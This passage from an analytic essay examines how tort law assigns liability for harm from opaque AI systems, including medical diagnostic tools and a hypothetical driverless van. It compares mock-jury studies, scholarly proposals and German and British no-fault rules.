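Studies of doctors' liability provide better evidence that information about an AI system can change a verdict, though the information was the system's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants, who considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the team's earlier work found that mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when told the system's error rates.

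A juror can use an error rate without knowing how the network reads a scan. If the system often raises false alarms, a careful doctor has good reason to overrule it. In the van case, the error rate at dusk would instead count against the defendant.

The team's follow-up varied only the radiologist's routine. Its 282 participants read about a patient who suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. The patient's outcome was the same in both versions, so participants were apparently judging the radiologist's diligence. Grayson Baird, one of the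 researchers, warns that doctors may stop disagreeing with AI for fear of lawsuits, and that patients will then undergo unnecessary tests.

Agreement with the AI seems to protect doctors in other kinds of case too. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor choosing a treatment that went on to harm the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The German doctors matter because courts there rely heavily on medical experts, not juries. Participants rated how reasonable the choice of chemotherapy dose was, from 1 to 7:

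| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's agreement added 0.42 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, whichever dose the doctor gave. The German doctors gave it the most weight when the dose was unusual. These effects are modest, and the averages were all above the middle of the scale, so the effects would probably decide only close cases. The researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing.

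### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the title phrase to name human operators who are blamed for harm caused by an automated system they had little control over. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which happened after ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to confused pilots. The certification rules counted the autopilot as working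 properly if it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could not have seen the fault, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer.

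Elish also applies the idea to the Uber crash in Tempe. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Prosecutors eventually charged only the operator, but she doesn't fit the idea perfectly, because she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. Elish chose famous accidents and wrote about public perceptions of blame, so her examples can't show how often courts make this mistake.

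Driving experiments conflict on whether people blame automated systems less than humans. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the automated system less than the human when the two shared the driving and both made mistakes. They also cite a 2021 study by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Both findings could be right, because people can blame a human who shares the driving, but a fully automated car has no human driver to blame. Lima and colleagues summarise other research that fits this explanation. It found that people hold the user more responsible when a car is partly automated, and the developer more responsible when it is fully automated. The jury in *Benavides*, a case about partial automation, assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla.

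With a driverless vehicle, the nearest human may be someone outside it. Elish suggests that Google's test cars might have provoked some rear-end collisions by driving more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, though those drivers took the blame. In the van case, the cyclist is the only person at the scene, and her missing lights would give jurors a reason to shift the machine's share of the blame to her.

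### From online participants to a jury

Researchers use invented cases partly because real ones are scarce. According to Penn State, most malpractice claims settle privately and the others take years. Invented cases also let researchers change a single fact and assign the versions at random, so a difference between groups is good evidence that the fact influenced people's judgement. The absolute numbers are much less reliable, and the 53% of online participants who found a breach may not match the share of juries that would find one.

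Participants who read a short written story do not see the injured person or hear lawyers cross-examine an expert, and the story settles facts that the two sides would dispute at trial. Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy studies, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on expert testimony and how jurors interact. Research on actual jurors suggests that their attitudes to the parties matter too. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people.

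Participants in these experiments also decided alone. If a quarter of people would blame the machine in a given case, as in Nguyen and colleagues' first phase, about 97% of randomly chosen 12-person juries would include at least one of them. The other jurors might persuade that person to assign the machine's share of the blame to the company, or they might come to blame the machine too and deduct its share from the victim's award.

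## Should liability depend on understanding the model?

Legislatures and judges decide what an injured person has to prove. They could require an explanation of how the model produced its output, count the lack of one against the company that used the model, or make someone pay whether or not the output can be explained. Legal scholars disagree about which is best, partly because they have different cases in mind, and a rule that suits a trading program may work badly for a hospital scanner or a delivery van.

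### When nobody could have predicted the output

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that two basic tools of fault law, intent and causation, fail when applied to opaque models. Courts establish what people meant and expected by questioning them and reading their emails. They cannot question a deep network, and its developers' emails may show only that the developers did not know what it would do. If even the developers could not foresee the harm, a reasonable person could not have either, so nobody is liable under a test based on foreseeability.

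To illustrate the causation problem, Bathaee describes an investment fund whose model buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the fund must prove that it relied on the lie. The model's data included figures that reflected the lie, such as research spending, but the model may have given them no weight. If the fund kept a copy of the model as it was on the day of the purchase, an expert can change the figures and see whether the model still buys the shares. Without the copy, the fund probably can't prove its case.

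This is a good argument for keeping old versions of a model, but it doesn't show that the fund needs an explanation. Bathaee thinks the claim would fail anyway against a "strong" black box, one whose inputs experts cannot even rank by importance. That seems too pessimistic, because an expert who reruns a model with different figures does not need a ranking.

Bathaee nevertheless opposes a legal duty to make models transparent, because some models may never become transparent, regulators would end up choosing designs, and only large firms could afford to comply. Bathaee instead proposes a sliding scale. If the model is transparent and a human supervises it, courts would apply the usual tests. If a human relies on an opaque model, courts would treat that reliance as evidence about the human's state of mind. If the model acts alone, courts would ask whether its maker or user took reasonable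 care in testing and deploying it. If it is also opaque, the maker or user would bear the risk of not understanding it, and courts would ask only whether the harm was a conceivable result of deploying such a system unsupervised.

The van was both opaque and unsupervised, and hitting a cyclist is an obvious risk of driving. Its maker would therefore nearly always pay, which comes close to strict liability. Bathaee accepts that result for dangerous uses but rejects strict liability as a general rule, arguing that developers cannot take precautions or buy adequate insurance against harm they cannot predict. The insurance argument is weak for vans, because an insurer can set a premium from how often they injure people without knowing why. If 1,000 vans cause 12 injuries a year at an average cost of €50,000, annual cover costs €600 per van plus expenses. The argument is stronger for a new kind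 of system with no accident record.

Other scholars think ordinary fault law is adequate. Lior argues in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* that courts should judge foreseeability at a general level. On this view, the van's maker had to foresee only that the network might miss cyclists, not that a red jacket might look like a stop sign. But if a court defines the risk too generally ("AI systems make mistakes"), every harm becomes foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability. The maker's own figure of one missed cyclist in 40 at dusk avoids this problem because it describes the risk quite precisely.

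Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey go further in *Untangling AI Liability*, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces. They argue that courts can often avoid the black box problem because the main legal standards are objective. A court can decide whether the company behaved reasonably or the design was defective without knowing what happened inside the model. They expect more difficulty in deciding which rule to apply to which kind of AI, and want different rules for different uses. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, by contrast, expect opacity to remain one of the most serious obstacles for victims who have to prove causation, whether they allege fault or a defect. Both views fit the van. A court can judge the decision to release it for use at dusk without examining the network, but perhaps cannot judge what effect better training would have had.

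Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell take a practical middle position in a paper that Dela Cruz (2022) summarises in *Dr Aaron Snoswell and Dr Henry Fraser presenting at ACM FAccT 2022*. They want lawyers to match each explanation to the specific fact they have to prove. They combine explanation methods with expert evidence and court procedure, and cover claims for misleading conduct, negligence and safety defects. If the cyclist complains that the maker advertised the van as safe at night, her expert needs to compare the van's behaviour with the advertisement. If she complains about the training, the expert needs a retrained network.

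Their starting point is the Trivago case, which is encouraging but was fairly easy, because the mismatch between the company's rankings and its advertising was itself the wrong and a well-funded regulator brought the case. The three researchers admit in Route Fifty that such work takes deep expertise and will probably be expensive, and they want regulators to make AI companies document their systems properly. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) similarly expects experts to testify about whether developers followed accepted practices, much as doctors testify in malpractice cases. That kind of explanation concerns the developers' work more than the model's reasoning.

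### Will doctors have to use explainable models?

Even if no statute requires explainable models, professional negligence law could lead doctors to use them. A doctor who can see why a model made a prediction may notice that the reason is bad. For example, if she knows that an X-ray network relied on the word "portable" in the image, she can ignore the prediction.

Suppose an explainable model is wrong about 60 patients in 1,000, and its explanations help doctors catch 30 of those errors. An opaque model is wrong about 40, but doctors catch 5. The explainable model is less accurate but harms fewer patients (30 rather than 35), so a careful doctor should choose it. If its explanations helped doctors catch only 15 errors, the opaque model would be the better choice. The right choice therefore depends on how well doctors use explanations, which a hospital can measure.

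A doctor may also be free to use an opaque model without having a duty to use it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) develops this distinction for English law, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that better statistical performance alone cannot create a duty to use a model. The duty arises only if health institutions have endorsed the model and doctors have enough information to judge when to use it and how to interpret its individual outputs. If opacity leaves a gap in the evidence because a party failed to keep or disclose information it controlled, the court may draw an inference against that party.

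This position gets harder to defend as models improve. Berz cites a 2025 Microsoft report on a diagnostic system that was right in up to 85% of case studies, while experienced physicians were less than a quarter as accurate. If a gap close to that size held up in real hospitals, a patient whose doctor ignored the system would have a strong complaint, whether or not its diagnosis could be explained. Berz's best reply is that a good average can hide systematic harm to a minority. A model that is right for 60% of a group making up one patient in 20, and for 97% of all other patients, is still right about 95% of the time overall.

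In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) ask how explainability changes what doctors do. They compare an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which justifies its conclusions as a doctor would.

Suppose the Oracle is right with probability p, and a doctor who is solely liable for an error loses L. A doctor who overrules a correct Oracle bears the whole loss, so overruling it costs pL on average. A doctor who follows a wrong Oracle can share the blame with its manufacturer and bears only a fraction s of the loss, so following it costs (1 − p)sL. Following it is cheaper whenever

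p > s / (1 + s)

If the doctor would bear half the loss, the threshold is one third. A doctor who cared only about liability would follow an Oracle that was wrong more often than right. Wei and colleagues see this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatments to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears the whole loss for following a wrong recommendation too, because its reasons should have revealed the mistake. Always agreeing now costs (1 − p)L. The alternative is to check each recommendation, which catches some errors but sometimes leads the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. Wei and colleagues give each doctor a diligence score k, from 0 to 1, and each system an explainability score E on the same scale. Checking is the cheaper strategy if

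k > (1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE]

This means k must be above 0.5 for a perfectly explainable system, and above 0.81 for a system that is right 70% of the time and only half explainable. Better explanations therefore give less diligent doctors a reason to think for themselves.

That conclusion assumes that better explanations always help, because the model sets the doctor's chance of catching an error at k × p × E. But a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis could make the error harder to spot. Wei and colleagues consider explanations that misrepresent how the system reached its conclusion, and would make the manufacturer solely liable if a diligent doctor could not have noticed the misrepresentation. However, the patient or doctor would have to prove that the explanation was unfaithful, which can be as hard as explaining the system itself.

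In the model, once a system is accurate enough for certification, explanations move liability from the manufacturer to the doctor, so Wei and colleagues expect manufacturers to value explainability above further accuracy. Manufacturers might then provide useful explanations, or ones just good enough that the doctor can be blamed for not reading them carefully. Doctors are already easier to hold liable than manufacturers. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries from 2000 to 2016, about 32 a year. They also point out that under Europe's safety-based test, a court might not call a diagnostic program defective just because it missed a lesion.

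The same shift would be less fair in a vehicle. If the van had a human supervisor and a screen showing "road sign" over the cyclist, the maker could say that the supervisor should have seen the mistake. But the supervisor would have had only a second or two to consider the explanation, while a radiologist may have several minutes.

### Are tests better than explanations?

*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) calls post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" because they come after the decision. It concludes that they are often of little value to policymakers who want transparency. A legislature that needs to know a model's reasons should require an interpretable model and accept that it may be less accurate. Rudin, as described earlier, disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate on tabular data.

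Babic and Cohen had made a similar case about medicine with other colleagues in *Science* in 2021. Their article, reported in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, argued that the consensus in favour of explainable medical AI overstates its benefits and understates its drawbacks. The alternative is to judge a model as we judge a drug, by whether it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) reaches a similarly sceptical view from legal theory, finding a persistent gap between the purposes for which law requires reasons and what machine learning can deliver.

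*Accountability of AI Under the Law* notes that people, too, are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, yet courts still ask them to. It argues that explanations should be available when a decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. It recommends holding AI systems to a similar standard for now, and argues that this is usually feasible because the legal question is mostly whether a certain factor changed the outcome. A test can often establish that, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

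Tests also have limits, since testers find only the failures they look for. Route Fifty describes a well-known system that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. If every wolf in the test photographs had also stood in snow, the system could have scored very well. An explanation that highlighted the snow would give testers a reason to try photographs of wolves on grass. A doubtful explanation can likewise be useful in a lawsuit if it suggests a test that someone can run.

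Test results are weaker evidence about a particular person. A test may show that a model misses 3% of tumours, but a patient whose tumour it missed needs to know whether a careful hospital would have found it. The test result can help her show that the hospital should not have relied on the model alone. To prove that this reliance changed her treatment, she would still need evidence about her own scan.

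### Holding a computer to a human driver's standard

The law could avoid most of this argument for road accidents by treating driving software as a "computer driver", as William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, the safety researcher, propose. Software that drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in the same circumstances would count as negligent, and its maker would pay.

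The "computer driver" is a legal fiction, since software cannot owe or pay anything. It lets a court judge the driving as it would judge a person's. If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits someone, the claimant has to prove that the light was red, but does not have to find a defect or propose a better design. Koopman's blog post *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) says that product liability should keep its usual role but should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. This division is sensible because few people could afford a product liability case over minor damage such as a dented door.

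The proposal to call software a driver also has a constitutional purpose in the United States, which is to keep power over liability with the states. The federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, so Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, worry that this power could shift to the federal government if software counts only as equipment.

The standard is in one respect stricter than product liability. A cyclist hit in daylight would struggle to prove a design defect if the network missed only one cyclist in 2,000 by day. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, she would win by showing that an attentive human would have stopped. A human driver who looks away and hits a cyclist cannot escape liability by showing that he passed 1,999 others safely. For the same reason, a maker could not defend a crash by showing that its vehicles were safer than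 humans on average. Koopman and Widen treat being safer on average as only one of several conditions for an acceptably safe vehicle, along with avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk on to vulnerable people.

In another respect the standard is more lenient, because the maker pays nothing if a careful human would also have crashed. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes two and a half seconds to react at night and then brakes as hard as the van needs nearly 50 metres to stop. The cyclist should therefore win if she was visible to a driver from 60 metres, but she might lose if she became visible only at 30 metres, even if the van's sensors had detected her much earlier. She could still claim that the van was defective because it failed to use that information, but that would again be a product liability case.

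The rule would treat the two parts of Cruise's San Francisco crash differently. If the company's consultants were right about what a human driver would have done, the first impact might not have been negligent, but driving on afterwards would have been. Cruise would therefore have been liable for dragging the woman, and no court would have needed to understand the mislabelled map or the raised leg.

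Driver assistance complicates liability because the human and the computer share the driving. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman propose four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional), each with fixed rules about who is responsible. For a period after a car hands back control, the human would not be held responsible for failing to prevent a crash. They argue that without such limits, manufacturers could use the complexity of the handover to avoid liability. This grace period would not have helped McGee in *Benavides*, because he was supposed to be supervising the whole time.

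The computer-driver idea is hard to apply outside driving. Nearly everyone has a sense of how a careful driver behaves, and medicine has professional standards, but nobody has a comparable picture of a careful human calculating 10,000 credit scores an hour. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, also warns against treating AI systems as if they were people. Kim argues that describing them as "autonomous" and "unexplainable" misleads tort lawyers about the real difficulty, which is that many people's actions contribute to the harm. The fiction of a computer driver is fairly safe as long as the maker is always liable for it, but it would do harm if a court asked what the computer could reasonably have known.

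### Paying without proof of fault

A legislature can drop the comparison with a careful driver and impose liability without fault, as Germany has done in some form since 1909. The keeper of a vehicle, usually the person or company that runs it at its own expense, must compensate anyone injured by its operation, whether or not the driver was careless. Only force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, excuses the keeper. The vehicle must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. This no-fault liability is limited to €5 million for deaths and injuries in a single accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm.

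The rule applies unchanged to a driverless van. The delivery company is the keeper, the van's operation broke the cyclist's leg, and the insurer pays. Liability does not depend on the wrong label, but the keeper can ask for a reduction if the cyclist's missing lights made her partly to blame.

Britain took a different approach to self-driving vehicles. It has no general no-fault rule for road accidents, so a victim normally has to prove that a driver was careless. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim directly. The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely. The main scheme for authorising them comes from a second Act, passed in 2024.

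That second Act sets a standard for putting such vehicles on the road, which is that they should be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The victim does not have to prove that the vehicle fell below this standard. But *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* points out that the claimant must still go through a slow and expensive court case if the insurer rejects the claim or says that the vehicle's user contributed to the accident. The parties may disagree about whether the vehicle was driving itself, and they need its log to resolve this.

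Explanation matters again once the insurer has paid, because the insurer may then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In Britain, it can claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the victim. To recover from the van's maker, it must prove carelessness or a defect, as the cyclist would have had to, without the help of the EU's new presumptions.

An insurer is much better placed than a cyclist to fight that case. It employs experts and sees many crashes involving the same vehicle. If one claim is worth £40,000 and the expert work costs £300,000, nobody will sue the maker over a single broken leg. With 30 similar claims, the insurer has £1.2 million at stake and a pattern to show the court. Instead of suing, it can also charge more to insure that model of van, which gives delivery companies a reason to buy a safer one.

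The British Act also lets the insurer recover its money from a policyholder who failed to install a software update that they knew was critical to safety, if that failure directly caused the accident. That could apply to the update that the delivery company put off. The company's defence would be that it did not know the update mattered for safety, because the maker never told it about the problem at dusk. The two companies would then argue over emails and release notes. The insurer would also have to show that the updated network would have recognised the cyclist in time, which it could do by rerunning the scene with the new software.

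No-fault rules suit road accidents because injuries are easy to recognise and vehicle insurance is already compulsory. They would be much harder to apply to credit decisions. A lender cannot compensate everyone it refuses, so a court would have to decide which refusals were wrongful, the kind of question a no-fault rule avoids.

### Responsibility for choices made in training

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes tracing harm back to the people who shaped a model rather than focusing on the finished model. Hilbert observes that every machine learning system starts with a goal that a human chose. Other people then select the training data, decide where to use the system, give it instructions and monitor it afterwards. At each of these five layers, a court would ask whether the choice was attributable to a given party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind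 of harm, and how large that party's share of responsibility should be.

Someone at the van's maker decided how heavily training should penalise a missed cyclist compared with a false alarm. Someone chose how many dusk images to include, and someone approved the van for use at all hours. The delivery company postponed the update. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The designer chooses the odds and is responsible for them, even though the designer doesn't choose any particular roll. By that reasoning, the maker is responsible for choosing to release a network that missed one cyclist in 40, even though it did not choose to mislabel this one.

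Hilbert's most persuasive example is an American healthcare algorithm that decided which patients should get extra care. Its designers used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Nobody had to interpret the model to find the fault, which lay in the goal its designers had set.

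American courts have started to examine design choices in a similar way. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about social media's effects on a young user, the judge held that the federal law protecting platforms from liability for other people's posts did not cover design decisions such as beauty filters. The jury awarded damages, including punitive damages, against Meta and Google. However, Hilbert overstates the trend in places. For example, he writes that a court held Workday liable in *Mobley v. Workday*, when the judge had only allowed the claims to proceed.

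Tracing choices identifies defendants better than it proves causation. Every product results from human decisions, so showing that someone chose the training data does not show that a different choice would have saved the cyclist's leg. Hilbert concedes that opacity leaves a gap in the proof of causation and proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect whenever a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This presumption is broader than those in the EU, which generally require the claimant to show more than the harm.

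Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, also stresses that people control the data, design, training and testing, but finds that the law offers few remedies to people hurt by unsafe AI products. When several companies contributed to the harm, Hilbert suggests using compensation funds as a model. The American vaccine fund, financed by an excise tax on each dose, makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund can compensate people quickly, but a careless developer pays no more than a careful one unless the charges depend on each company's record.

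### The cyclist's claim under each rule

The table shows how these rules apply to the crash, assuming that each one covers the van and that her missing lights might reduce her award under any of them.

| Rule | Who pays | What the cyclist must prove | Maker's incentive to build a system it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The maker, the delivery company or both | Careless testing, release or updating, and that it caused the crash | Mixed: an explanation may clear the maker or supply evidence against it |
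| Bathaee's sliding scale | The maker or the delivery company | That such harm was a conceivable result of deploying an opaque van unsupervised | Strong: opacity itself counts against the maker |
| Computer driver | The maker | That an attentive human would have avoided her | Weak in court, but useful for preventing crashes |
| German keeper liability | The delivery company's insurer | That the van's operation injured her | Indirect: through the insurer's claim against the maker and through premiums |
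| British insurer-first rule | The van's insurer | That the van was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash | Indirect, as in Germany |
| EU product liability | The maker | A defect and causation, with presumptions to help her | Fairly strong: the maker may need an explanation to rebut a presumption |
| Hilbert's presumption | Each company, according to its choices | That the system caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Strong: the maker must justify its design |

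The German and British rules are the easiest for the cyclist to use. She could probably prove her claim with the van's log and her medical records. But these rules do less to establish whether the maker behaved badly, and that may never be known if the insurer decides not to sue.

The last column needs a qualification, because under a fault rule a company's knowledge can be used against it. If the maker studies its network and finds that it confuses red jackets with stop signs, the cyclist's lawyer can use that study to prove that the crash was foreseeable. A maker worried about lawsuits might prefer not to run the study. Courts can counter this by treating the failure to test as carelessness, but they first have to decide how much testing is enough. If the maker has to pay regardless of what it knew, the study doesn't increase its liability and may prevent the next crash. A rule that doesn't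 require an explanation could therefore give engineers more reason to look for one, provided that the company that trained the network ends up paying for the crashes.
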